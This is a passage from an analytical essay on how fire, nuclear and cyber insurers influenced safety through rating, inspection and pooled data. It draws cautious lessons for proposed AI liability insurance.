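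Selecting good customers helped keep losses low. Atkinson judged a mill's managers as well as its buildings, and he dropped one large mill whose worst building burned down soon afterwards. As with the boilers that British insurers rejected, dropping it improved the company's figures without preventing a fire. Paper mills are better evidence that the rules prevented fires. Their losses had been far above average, but instead of simply dropping them, the companies raised their rates and persuaded the owners to change how they built and protected their mills. During the 1890s the Boston company never paid more than $5,000 for a fire at a paper mill.

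The mills were also similar enough for an engineer to judge them consistently. Atkinson and his chief inspector separately graded every insured property from one to five. They differed by two points on one property and by one point on fewer than ten. They had worked together for years, so their grades were not fully independent, but the agreement suggests that they applied a common standard. Their experience made up for limited statistics. When Atkinson divided the company's business into ten classes, only three contained enough properties to establish a reliable rate.

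Having few members may have helped the mutuals' members trust one another, which is also part of the appeal of proposals for a mutual of AI developers. One firm returned nearly $10,000 when it found that its insurers had overpaid a claim. But losses fell as the system grew, and by 1900 the factory mutuals insured about $1 billion of property, so peer pressure seems to have mattered less than regular inspection and the power to refuse cover. Part of the improvement also came from changes the insurers did not control, such as the switch from oil lamps to electric light.

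### The buildings and people left out

Even in 1900 the factory mutuals covered only about 4 percent of insured fire risks in the United States. They mostly insured large factories whose owners could afford pumps, sprinklers and a trained fire crew. Atkinson thought mutual insurance was unsafe for crowded city districts, because a careful owner had no control over a dangerous building next door. In 1914 a fire in Salem, Massachusetts, spread through cheap wooden tenements and reached a large cotton mill.

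The policies also covered property, not the deaths of workers. Some rules protected both. According to McSwain's (2000) review of Sara Wermiel's history of fireproof buildings, the companies required sprinklers, outside ladders and stairways separated from the workrooms. But a building could survive a fire that killed the people inside. When fire broke out at New York's Triangle Shirtwaist Company in 1911, the building's iron, steel and tile structure held up well, but many workers died. Several of the doors opened inward, and one may have been locked.

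Atkinson's account of the Pemberton Mill shows the same gap. The mill collapsed and then caught fire in 1860, killing scores of workers, but he discusses it only as a dispute over how much the insurers owed for a building that had fallen down before it burned. He did care about people's safety, and for many years he urged Boston officials to replace useless fire escapes on the city's schools. He failed because he had no power over the schools, whereas he could refuse to insure a mill.

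## Fire rates, city inspections and building codes

Stock companies insured most American property outside the large mills, and for much of the nineteenth century they did little to make it safer. According to the historian Sara Wermiel, critics accused insurers of making cities more dangerous by charging the same for safe and unsafe buildings. In 1900 Atkinson, who ran a rival factory mutual, described ordinary underwriting as "betting that bad risks will not burn". Marc Schneiberg told Rhodes that even in 1904 insurers typically didn't offer owners lower rates for fire-resistant construction.

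Baranoff's *Shaped by Risk* (2005), a summary of her dissertation, puts US fire losses at $656 million in 1866 and $3.5 billion in 1900, both in 2000 dollars. The population roughly doubled over that period, so the loss per person rose about two and a half times. Part of the increase came from the growth of cities full of valuable goods, but the spread of fire insurance had clearly not brought losses under control.

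### Fires that bankrupted insurers

An insurer can predict its claims fairly well if each fire is independent of the others. A conflagration, a fire that spreads from building to building, causes many claims at once. In 1835 a conflagration destroyed New York's business district and bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 fire insurers, most of which had insured little property elsewhere. Baranoff gives these results for four later fires:

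| Fire | Insurers that failed | Share of insured losses paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1871 | 68 of about 200 | about 40% |
| Boston, 1872 | 32 | about 70% |
| Baltimore, 1904 | a few, all from Maryland | about 90% |
| San Francisco, 1906 | 20 suspended business, some temporarily | about 90% |

Policyholders fared much better after the San Francisco fire of 1906 than after the Chicago fire of 1871, although the San Francisco fire burned more buildings (at least 25,000, compared with about 18,000). Between the two fires, insurers had changed how they spread their risks and set their prices.

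Insurers had begun by expanding into other cities, and by 1860 national companies that sold through local agents had largely replaced purely local ones. This did not save the companies that failed after the Chicago fire, because competition had kept premiums close to the cost of ordinary fires. An insurer that charged extra for a disaster expected once in a generation would have lost its customers long before the disaster came.

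Companies also limited how much they could lose in one place by rarely covering more than $10,000 on one property or even within one block. This limit worked well if a fire burned a few blocks. In San Francisco more than 500 blocks burned, so a company with $10,000 on each would have lost over $5 million.

To keep premiums high enough to cover such losses, insurers had to stop undercutting each other. Seventy-five companies formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters in 1866 to set uniform rates, but they were competing on price again by 1870. A second attempt after the Chicago and Boston fires also collapsed, and in 1877 the Board left rates to local boards of insurance agents.

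The local boards lasted because their members needed each other to insure large buildings. A large commercial building might have policies from twenty or more companies, each covering $1,000 or $2,000, and an agent who cut prices risked losing his share of this business. Higher premiums allowed insurers to build up reserves, which paid most of the claims from the Baltimore and San Francisco fires. The boards' price agreements therefore helped policyholders recover from conflagrations before these became rare.

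According to *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force*, the Board's president announced in 1907 that the San Francisco fire had wiped out every dollar of underwriting profit since 1860 and left a net loss of nearly $80 million. But this calculation leaves out what insurers earned by investing their funds, which the New York State Legislature's *Report of the Joint Committee of the Senate and Assembly* (1911) includes. The inquiry behind that report, usually called the Merritt Committee, found that the six largest American companies had earned an average of 10.1 percent a year on their shareholders' money from 1890 to 1909, despite losing 14 percent in 1906. The six smallest had earned 4.5 percent, little more than they could have made from bonds and mortgages.

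Policyholders in other states helped to rebuild the reserves. In 1906 New York's insurers added a charge called the "San Francisco Advance" to their rates. Local agents in Wisconsin resisted a similar increase, so the state's policyholders did not pay a share. The Merritt Committee warned that if every state did the same, the state where a conflagration happened would have to bear the whole cost.

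Nobody knew how much to charge for conflagrations. The committee estimated that four great fires in forty years had cost insurers about $400 million. It spread this sum over fifty years and the twenty largest cities, and concluded that conflagrations accounted for 30 to 40 percent of premiums there, including about $10 million a year in New York. But $400 million over fifty years is only $8 million a year for all twenty cities, so the committee either adjusted for growth without explaining how or made a mistake. It admitted that one fire in New York could make the calculation ridiculous and bankrupt most of the world's insurers. Because insurers could not price this risk reliably, they had good reason to reduce it.

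Stock insurers could also profit from prevention in ordinary years, because they set premiums before they knew what the claims would be. Suppose an insurer charges $100 for every $55 of claims it expects. If prevention cuts claims to $50, the insurer keeps the $5 until rates come down. If claims rise to $60, it earns $5 less until rates go up. Stock insurers could therefore tolerate high, steady losses, but rising losses hurt them, especially once customers and politicians began to resist higher rates.

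### What an open elevator shaft cost

Some local boards already used schedule rating before the Baltimore fire, and reformers wanted it to spread. The Merritt Committee explained the method with a hypothetical example. The insurer starts with the rate for a standard building, here a five-storey brick commercial building with 5,000 square feet on each floor and closed elevator shafts. The building it is rating has eight storeys, 7,000 square feet on each floor, open elevator shafts and fire extinguishers.

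| Feature | Cents per $100 of insurance |
|---|---|
| Standard building | 50 |
| Three extra storeys | +32 |
| 2,000 extra square feet per floor | +6 |
| Open elevator shafts | +6 |
| Fire extinguishers | −5 |
| Final rate | 89 |

At this rate, a $100,000 policy costs $890 a year. Enclosing the elevator shafts would save the owner $60 a year, so if the work cost $300, it would pay for itself in five years. Unenclosed shafts were a real danger. In the building where the Baltimore fire began, superheated air rushed up one shortly before an explosion blew off the roof. The owner of an existing building could do little about the $320 charge for extra storeys, but someone planning a new building could take it into account.

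Another common schedule, devised by A. F. Dean, used percentages instead of fixed amounts. A 12 percent charge for open shafts would add 6 cents to a base rate of 50 cents, but 12 cents to a base rate of a dollar. This reflected the greater danger that the same defect often poses in a badly constructed building.

Insurance brokers had a reason to tell clients how to get a lower rate, because they could otherwise lose them to a broker who did. The committee reported that owners generally recovered the cost of sprinklers through lower premiums in two to five years. It called schedule rating by far the most powerful force for better construction in the country.

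The committee made that claim more confidently than its evidence justified. It said that losses rose after price wars, when insurers abandoned their schedules and owners let rubbish pile up and dismissed their watchmen. But it gave no figures, and losses may also have risen because insurers competing for customers accepted worse buildings.

Schedule rating also left out most buildings. In the main part of New York City, about five-sixths of buildings were insured at a standard minimum rate for their type. These were mostly houses, churches, schools and small shops with flats above them, where the premium was probably too small to justify a detailed survey. Only about 50,000 commercial, industrial and similar buildings had individual ratings.

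Even where insurers used schedules, owners of the most dangerous buildings often paid too little. Owners with large premiums bargained hard, while householders with small ones rarely complained. The committee found that rates were generally too high for safe property and too low for hazardous property, which gave the owners of hazardous buildings less reason to improve them. Because companies did not share their claims records, the people who wrote the schedules had to rely largely on judgment to decide how much to charge for each defect.

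### Inspecting whole cities

A lower rate might persuade an owner to close an elevator shaft, but no single owner could lay larger water mains for a city. The Baltimore fire of February 1904, which burned for more than 30 hours and destroyed over 1,500 buildings, drew attention to this problem. Firefighters from Washington found that their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. The frames of the city's "fire-proof" buildings survived, but their contents burned. Wermiel concluded that such buildings could help stop a conflagration, but not if they stood among firetraps.

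The National Board responded with standards for city water supplies, fire departments and firefighting equipment. It also appointed a Committee of Twenty, whose engineers had studied 55 large cities by May 1906. The work cost $183,635, or about $3,300 a city. Baltimore's insurance claims had come to $55 million, 300 times the programme's cost. No insurer had much reason to pay for this alone, so the Board charged its members in proportion to their premiums.

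Many cities acted on the engineers' advice. St Louis, which the engineers first inspected in March 1905, dealt with 55 percent of their recommendations within a year. Crawford and Goh report that 43 cities spent $5 million on their fire defences within eighteen months of the committee's first report. *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* gives a total of more than $37 million for 42 cities. The two totals may count different things, such as money spent and money promised. Some of the cities may also have planned improvements before the engineers arrived. But even the lower total is 27 times what the inspections cost.

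San Francisco was not one of the 42 cities. In October 1905 the Board's engineers reported that it had "violated all underwriting traditions and precedents by not burning up". They credited its fire department with preventing this and warned that firefighters could not prevent a disaster indefinitely. Six months later an earthquake started fires all over the city and broke the water mains.

The city's insurers had done little about the danger either. According to an account on Guardians of the City, the website of the San Francisco fire department's museum, people had predicted the fire so often that nobody believed it any more. Claims had been only 20 to 30 percent of premiums for years, and companies kept selling policies freely. The engineers had identified the danger correctly, but the long run of profits made the business seem safe to underwriters. Better defences might not have saved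 San Francisco after the earthquake, but insurers could have sold less cover there.

In 1905 the Board also published a model building code. It sent a revised edition to the mayor and fire chief of every city with more than 5,000 people, and many cities adopted the code, sometimes with changes. Insurers bargained with local officials and business groups, offering lower rates across a city if it passed a building code or cleared a dangerous group of buildings. An owner could then pay less for insurance without changing his own building.

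City officials did not always act on the engineers' reports. In 1909 the National Association of Credit Men, a business group concerned with trade credit, complained that officials too often treated the reports with "an indifference akin to contempt". A code that covers only new buildings also takes decades to make a city safer. The Merritt Committee blamed New York's conflagration risk mainly on thousands of old buildings, and suggested making sprinklers compulsory in some types of building, such as schools and crowded factories.

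The Board later turned its inspections into a system for grading cities. It gave points for shortcomings in the water supply, the fire department and other defences, and used the total to place each city in one of ten classes, which insurers could use to set rates. The Insurance Services Office, a company that collects data and rates risks for insurers, still runs a similar system. Its 2020 survey put San Francisco in class 1, the best, according to the San Francisco Fire Department's *ISO Rating for San Francisco*. The survey graded how well the city could fight a fire, which only partly determines how much it would lose in one.

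### The bargain with the states

The agreements that kept premiums high were a form of price-fixing, and policyholders resented them. Ohio banned them in 1885, and by 1906 nineteen states had similar "anti-compact" laws. In states that banned open agreements, private raters sold insurers "advisory" rates, which most of the leading companies followed. Rate increases after the Baltimore and San Francisco fires caused more anger, and in 1909 Kansas began to regulate rates directly.

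The New York legislators who set up the Merritt Committee in 1910 hoped to uncover corruption or profiteering in fire insurance. The committee sent more than 600 letters to business organisations inviting complaints and received about a dozen. After hearing 117 witnesses on fire insurance, it concluded that profits were mostly modest and that price competition did more harm than good.

The committee argued that even the largest company had too few claims to work out the right rate for every kind of building, so insurers needed to cooperate. If they competed freely on price, powerful customers would bargain for discounts. An owner would have less reason to repair a building if he could get the same discount by threatening to switch insurers. Companies might also cut their prices so far that they could not pay the claims after a conflagration.

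The committee thought insurers should have to charge rates that matched the risk, and be able to prove it, in return for the right to fix prices together. They could not yet do so because each company treated its claims records as a trade secret. About twenty companies in Chicago had pooled their records, but only to decide which customers to accept. A few underwriters objected that sharing the data would take the fun out of the business. The committee replied that the only trade secret the records could contain was that some rates were too high and others too low. It added that the card-sorting machines used for the national census could now process the records.

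The committee recommended that New York let insurers agree on rates and keep to them. In exchange, the associations that set the rates would have to file them with the state, accept close supervision, keep records and hear complaints. They would also have to stop licensing brokers, a power they had used to enforce their rates. The committee did not want the state to set rates itself, partly because politicians would always face pressure to lower them.

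A 1911 New York law provided for state review of rates and, according to Baranoff, required companies to submit uniform figures on premiums and losses for the first time. Every major American insurer did business in New York, so the requirement affected the whole country. In 1914 the National Board created an Actuarial Bureau to collect the data. The bureau began with 584 types of property but had reduced them to 26 by 1932, because many had too few fires to give useful figures. More than 20 states had approved joint rate-making by 1920.

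Insurers wrote schedules, inspected 55 cities and published a model code before they had pooled their claims data. They could recognise defects without that data because engineers already understood why a fire climbs an open shaft and why firefighters need water pressure. Pooled data later helped insurers decide how much to charge for a defect.

### Pooled data without agreed prices

Federal antitrust law did not apply to these agreements until 1944, because the Supreme Court had ruled in the 1860s that insurance was not interstate commerce. That year the Court reversed itself and found that an association that set rates in several southern states had violated the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels. Insurers lobbied Congress for relief, and in 1945 it passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act. The act left regulation to the states and gave insurers a limited exemption from antitrust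 law.

By the 1950s every state had a law on insurance rates, and many states required insurers to get approval before using new rates. The system loosened after a Senate inquiry in 1959 concluded that competition should be the main control on prices. By the 1970s the rates that joint bureaus published were officially only advisory. According to a Cato Institute article, the Insurance Services Office stopped publishing even advisory rates in 1990. It now publishes what insurers can expect to pay in claims, and each company adds its own expenses and profit.

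Insurers kept pooling data on losses after they had largely stopped agreeing on prices, which shows that competitors can share this information without also setting prices together. The Merritt Committee thought in 1911 that insurers needed to do both. That was reasonable at the time, because competition had repeatedly driven premiums too low to cover the losses from a conflagration.

### Why did city-wide fires end?

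The historian Peter Charles Hoffer, whom Rhodes quotes, calls the Baltimore fire the last in America to grow from a single source and destroy the core of a city. Insurers deserve some of the credit for there being no more such fires, because they paid engineers to find weaknesses in cities' fire defences, wrote a model code and gave owners and officials a financial reason to make improvements.

Others besides insurers did much of the fire-safety work and paid for most of it. Cities laid the water mains, ran the fire brigades and enforced the building codes. Electricity replaced many open flames, and wiring standards, which insurers had helped write, reduced its dangers. Wermiel considered the iron or steel skeleton frame the pivotal change in fire-resistant construction. According to McSwain, she also argued that because fireproof buildings cost so much more than ordinary ones, government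 contracts and building codes were important in getting industry to develop better materials.

The Merritt Committee reported that Europeans lost one-seventh as much per person to fire as Americans, even though European fire departments were far less efficient. It attributed part of the difference to climate and American haste. European cities also contained more brick and stone, because Europe had less cheap timber. This suggests that American cities would have become safer as they replaced their wooden buildings, even without insurers' schedules or inspections.

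Insurers probably made the change happen sooner. The best evidence is that cities spent money soon after the Board's engineers inspected them and told them what was wrong. But none of these histories compares later fire losses in cities that followed the advice with losses in similar cities that ignored it. That comparison would be much stronger evidence than the national decline in conflagrations, which had many causes.

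The effect of building standards has been measured better for storms than for fire. An American research institute founded by property insurers in 1979 runs FORTIFIED, a voluntary standard for homes built to withstand hurricanes and other severe weather. Alabama requires insurers to give discounts to coastal owners who meet it. Crawford and Goh cite a study of insured homes in Alabama after Hurricane Sally in 2020, which found that FORTIFIED construction reduced the frequency of losses by at least 55 percent and the loss ratio by at least 51 percent. If every home in the study had met the standard, insurers would have saved about $100 million to $112 million. Owners who choose a stronger roof may also take better care of their homes, so construction may not explain the whole difference.

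A wildfire destroyed more than 90 percent of Paradise, California, in 2018. The town council later passed a law requiring people who rebuilt to follow the same institute's wildfire recommendations. In January 2025 Mercury became the first major insurer since the fire to start selling new homeowners' policies there. By the time Crawford and Goh wrote, the town had rebuilt about 2,600 homes, and Mercury had issued only fifty of these policies.

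## Nuclear and cyber insurance as later tests

Insurers of boilers, mills and city buildings could learn from many accidents, most of which damaged a single site. When American insurers began to cover nuclear reactors in the 1950s, they had almost no accidents to study, and one accident could cost more than they could pay. Cyber insurers, who cover data breaches and attacks on computer systems, have had plenty of claims, but attackers keep changing their methods. The two cases help show which of the five conditions for effective insurance matter most.

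### Who pays for a reactor accident

Utilities largely refused to enter the nuclear business without affordable insurance, according to Trout. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to carry liability cover and limited how much they could owe the public. Originally, pools of private insurers would pay first and the federal government would pay further claims, up to a limit of $560 million per accident, according to a paper in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

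Reactor owners now provide the second layer themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these amounts for July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
| Second | Owners of all 95 participating reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
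| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to another 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything more | Congress must decide whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

The first three rows add up to about $16.3 billion, which is the limit on the industry's liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). If an accident caused $2 billion of damage, the pool would pay $500 million and the owners would split the rest, at about $16 million a reactor. In a worse accident, an owner could owe $166 million because of a mistake at somebody else's plant. The second layer works much like the notes that New England's factory mutuals could call in from their members.

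*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar structure for AI. It credits Price-Anderson with giving private insurers the confidence to take on more nuclear risk. It also says the government covers the top layer, although current law only commits Congress to consider paying.

The pool and the cap turned an enormous possible loss into one that insurers could bear. In a 1981 report in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Chernick and colleagues calculated that the worst possible single accident in 1980 would have cost the pools $460 million. Foreign reinsurers would have paid half, and the other half was about 4 percent of a year's profits and less than 1 percent of net worth for the insurers they examined. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers did not have to worry about further claims on their other business.

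The only large test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered severe core damage. The pools had $140 million of liability cover. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, reimbursed lost wages and later settled a class action. They paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs, so the payments never reached the upper layers of cover.

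### Inspectors and ratings

American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect and rate the plants it covers, and a plant's rating can add a surcharge to its basic premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with an industry safety index that is usually private. The engineers could apparently tell better-run plants from worse ones, though they may have relied partly on the same information as the regulator.

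Differences in premiums do not seem to have rewarded safety strongly. In 1981 the premium for liability cover at a single-reactor site ranged from $273,000 to $750,000. According to a 1974 account cited by Chernick and colleagues, such differences depended mainly on the size of the reactor and the people and property nearby. These factors determine how much damage an accident would do, and an owner can't change them by running the plant more carefully.

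The average price has barely changed since then either. The owner of a single reactor paid about 0.24 percent of the sum insured in 1981 and about 0.22 percent in 2025, even though, by Trout's account, serious incidents have become more than ten times rarer. The pool has refunded unused premiums after ten years, so owners may have gained something from the improved safety.

Insurers had more influence through a condition of membership. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by utilities, covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement power. It requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and spread good practice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that when one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the company's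 board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs.

After Three Mile Island, the regulator began to require on-site property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion for each reactor site, so that owners could pay to clean up after an accident. NEIL is the only company that sells them this cover. An owner therefore has to join INPO to get the insurance it needs to keep its licence.

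Owners also had strong reasons of their own to avoid accidents, because insurance covered only part of their losses. In 1981 NEIL paid nothing for the first 26 weeks of a shutdown and at most $2 million a week after that, while replacing a large reactor's output with power from oil cost about $6.6 million a week. Estimates for decontaminating the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island had reached about $1 billion, more than three times the $300 million that property insurance was expected to pay.

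### Did insurers know the odds?

Trout argues that nuclear insurers priced the risk with remarkable accuracy "at least as early as the 1970s", despite having very little data. By his account, they estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). The Rasmussen report, a 1975 government study, had estimated one per 20,000. If Trout is right, insurers can judge a dangerous new technology better than government experts, even before it has had many accidents.

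But the figure of 1 in 400 did not come from the insurers. Chernick and colleagues inferred it from the premiums charged in 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. They worked backwards from the price:

P = R × F × (1 − N) / (S × A)

P is the yearly probability of a major accident and R is the premium. N is the share of the premium spent on expenses, F is the share of losses that major accidents cause, and S is the average cost of such an accident to the insurer. A adjusts for refunds, interest and similar items. For the average liability policy, R was $380,000, N was 30 percent and F was 99 percent. If A is 1 and S is $92.5 million, P is about 1 in 350.

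The result depends heavily on that last assumption. If every major accident cost the full policy limit of $160 million, the same premium would imply a probability of about 1 in 600. After comparing several policies and assumptions, Chernick and colleagues estimated the probability at about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

By 1981, an insurer could have reached a similar number by counting accidents. Large American reactors cooled by ordinary water had operated for a total of 416 reactor-years, with one accident severe enough to close a reactor permanently. The premiums set that year are therefore not evidence that insurers had foreseen the danger.

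Denenberg's 1973 estimate, based on the pool's rates, was 1 in 1,700. Chernick and colleagues did not adopt his method because he had used the price of the last million dollars of cover. Owners had to buy the full amount, so the price of one slice may have meant little to the insurer. Still, his is the only one of these insurance figures that predates the accident.

By early 1981, American water-cooled reactors of all sizes had operated for 517 reactor-years. If each reactor-year carried the same independent risk, the three estimates give these chances of at least one accident in that time:

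| Estimate per reactor-year | Basis | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | Premiums in 1981 | 73% |
| 1 in 1,700 | Premiums in 1973 | 26% |
| 1 in 20,000 | Rasmussen report, 1975 | 3% |

Three Mile Island was bad luck if the 1973 figure was right, but very surprising if the government's figure was right. This supports a weaker version of Trout's claim, namely that insurers charged as if accidents were much more likely than the Rasmussen report implied.

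However, the Rasmussen estimate was for a core melting, while the estimate implied by the premiums covered any large claim. At Three Mile Island, insurers paid heavily for economic losses even though relatively little radiation escaped. Chernick and colleagues thought the two estimates were "not necessarily inconsistent". Insurers also tend to charge more when they are unsure of a risk, as Trout himself notes in his 2024 paper, so a high premium may reflect how little the insurer knew about the odds.

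Trout says a retrospective study from 1992 showed that the insurers had been more accurate. The study is Taylor (1992), *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, a staff report to the regulator's chairman. It doesn't discuss insurers' estimates. It tracks how the combined danger from events that could have led to core damage changed between 1969 and 1990. Taylor was confident in the trend but warned that the absolute accident rate, which Trout's claim depends on, was very uncertain.

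A different study fits his claim better. It used the same kind of near misses to estimate 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or roughly 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 per reactor-year, as described in a notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982). According to a letter in the Commission's files (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1983), INPO replied that this was thirty times too high, which would put the rate between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 7,000, much closer to the Rasmussen report's estimate. But INPO had counted operating years up to 1982 without adding the near misses from the last few of them, and it assumed that repairs made after past accidents would work. Its method estimated how safe reactors would be after those repairs, not how safe they had been in the 1970s.

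Insurers' prices were probably in the right range for the reactors of the 1970s, but there is little evidence that insurers knew this before Three Mile Island, and even less that they knew it precisely.

Even a rough estimate affected how much it made sense to spend on inspection. If a major accident cost the pool $92.5 million, an annual risk of 1 in 400 meant an expected loss of about $231,000 per reactor each year. At 1 in 20,000, the expected loss was less than $5,000, which would hardly have paid for an engineer's visit.

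### Who made reactors safer?

Trout says that American nuclear plants improved "in no small part thanks to insurers", but Taylor describes much of the same improvement without mentioning insurers. In the 1970s a few very dangerous events dominated the record, such as the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama and the 1978 loss of cooling water at Rancho Seco in California. Nothing comparable happened in the 1980s, although less serious events continued at a fairly steady rate.

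Taylor's staff mainly credited the requirements the regulator imposed after Three Mile Island. Plants had to improve the backup system that supplies cooling water, which made it 5 to 100 times more reliable. They also had to provide emergency power to cool the seals on their pumps. New emergency procedures let operators respond to symptoms before they had worked out the cause. After another serious event in 1985, the regulator started a watch list of badly run plants and focused its inspections less on paperwork.

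The industry also made changes. In 1984 a utility committee set a goal of no more than three unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor in 1985. INPO tracked the shutdowns, analysed their causes and recommended ways to prevent them. By 1990 the average was about 1.6. Taylor also thought that INPO's plant evaluations had contributed significantly to the improvement, but he said that nobody could measure how much of it came from the regulator, INPO or individual utilities.

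Taylor led the regulator's staff, so he had a reason to emphasize its work. But the regulator could order a plant to change its equipment or shut down, whereas the pool could only raise a premium, give advice or refuse cover. Insurers probably contributed most by helping to make INPO hard for owners to ignore. The law required every owner to buy cover, so there are no uninsured reactors for comparison, and we cannot tell how much insurance contributed to the decline in accidents.

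### The hopes of 2012

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to report breaches of personal information. Customers started to sue over the breaches. According to a 2015 survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, a breached company spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers offered to cover breaches first because the reporting laws had produced at least some data about them. Other attacks mostly stayed secret, since companies had little reason to publicize their failures.

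In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would do for computer security what they had done for fire safety, by learning from their claims which security measures worked and rewarding customers who adopted them. Insurers could also update their requirements each year, while a government rule might take many years to write.

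The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff say it did little to make computer systems more secure. Insurers relied on long questionnaires about measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication and still have old accounts without it, and an attacker needs only one such account.

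Closer inspection was expensive, and brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep the process simple. An insurer that asked for too much could lose the customer to a competitor. Most insurers therefore settled for crude pricing based on revenue and industry.

Cyber insurers' pricing was about as crude as Fitch's formula for boiler premiums, but they had nothing comparable to boiler inspections to make up for it.

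In 2019 and 2020 a sharp rise in ransomware claims surprised insurers. In these attacks, criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Insurers had been collecting claims for well over a decade by then, but old claims were a poor guide to future attacks because attackers, unlike corrosion in a boiler, adapt to the measures meant to stop them.

Insurers also learned less than they could have from the attacks they covered. After a breach, the insurer often provides a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer may not want investigators to write down which safeguards were missing, because the company's opponents could obtain the record and use it in court. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers' claims files therefore don't always show which protections were in place. Trout adds that some lawyers have prevented outside investigators from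 sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. This may reduce the damages in a lawsuit, but it makes it harder for the company and its insurer to prevent another breach.

### What good loss ratios can hide

Trout thinks cyber insurers have priced their overall risk fairly well. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $60 million and $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was 32.4 percent, lower than in previous years. Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 but have since returned to their earlier levels. Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic, when employees suddenly began working from home on poorly protected systems.

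The pandemic probably made the losses worse, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the rise in ransomware to 2019, before the pandemic began. The good result for 2017 may also partly reflect high prices and limited coverage. By Trout's own rule of thumb, a loss ratio below 40 percent suggests that insurers are charging too much, and he acknowledges that they used exclusions and low limits to protect themselves against the worst attacks.

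A good loss ratio shows only that an insurer collected enough money to pay its claims. The stock fire insurers of the nineteenth century could be profitable while cities became more dangerous. Growth in the insurance market is equally weak evidence that insurers improve safety. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that cyber insurance has become a $16.6 billion business in the United States, and they expect AI cover to develop in a similar way. Even if they are right, AI insurers could have little effect on safety.

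### Will AI insurance follow the same course?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI liability insurance to repeat the failures of cyber insurance. Companies do not have to report most AI incidents, and victims may never learn that an attacker used AI. The technology also changes so quickly that data from old insurance claims is misleading. Insurers lack the experts to assess a developer's systems, and competition will discourage them from hiring enough. Engineers do not agree on which safeguards an insurer should demand. Many companies depend on a few AI models, so one failure could affect a large share of an insurer's customers.

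In their view, insurers in this position will help customers limit their liability without making AI much safer. For example, an insurer might require symbolic safeguards that look good in court, or bring in lawyers early to keep evidence out of a lawsuit. The authors do not expect this for every use of AI. Self-driving car crashes are hard to hide and may become common enough to provide useful data, and for years a few insurers have sold guarantees that an AI product will perform a narrow task.

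Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require companies to report incidents and test their systems before harm occurs. They admit that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to require, but a regulator can at least make companies hand over the information. The US Congress did not pass a law requiring reports of major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Washington meeting. Schwarcz and Wolff think Congress could have passed it twenty years earlier if officials had not expected insurers to collect the data.

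One of their figures shows how easily poor data can mislead. They cite a 2025 IBM survey in which 13 percent of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those companies had no access controls for their AI systems. An insurer can't know whether access controls help without also knowing how many of the companies without a breach had them, so it could be wrong to require them based on this survey alone.

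Trout agrees with much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have begun to solve the problem. They now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses, and some get information from the large cloud companies that host those systems. Insurers also broadly agree on which protections to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that looks for attacks on individual computers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication standard.

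These changes address part of the complaint about questionnaires. A scan can find an exposed server without relying on the customer's answer, and it costs far less than a visit. But it detects some defects better than others, and an outside scan may miss an old account without multi-factor authentication. In 2026, CSIS still held that the market had matured without the means to verify customers' security.

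Trout does not give a figure for how much scanning or required controls have reduced claims. Lower losses since 2021 are not enough to show that these measures worked, because premiums also rose, and higher premiums lower the loss ratio even if the number of attacks stays the same. A good test would follow similar companies whose insurers introduced a requirement at different times, and count attacks as well as claims. It would also need to account for insurers turning away the worst-protected companies, as Britain's boiler insurers turned away bad boilers.

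Multi-factor authentication was also known before insurers required it, so the cyber record is better evidence that insurers can spread an established precaution than that they can discover a new one.

### Which conditions mattered?

Insurers need to know what causes losses, and loss data appears to be helpful but not essential for finding out. Nuclear insurers had almost no accidents to study, but they could inspect and rate plants because engineers understood how a reactor could lose its cooling water. Cyber insurers had many more claims but often could not tell which protections had prevented an attack.

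Reliable inspection looks necessary, but it was much easier to pay for in nuclear power, where a pool covers fewer than 100 reactors and receives an average of $1.5 million a year from each site. A cyber insurer with many small customers cannot send a team of engineers to each one. Cheap scanning could partly replace those visits if it detects the defects that lead to claims.

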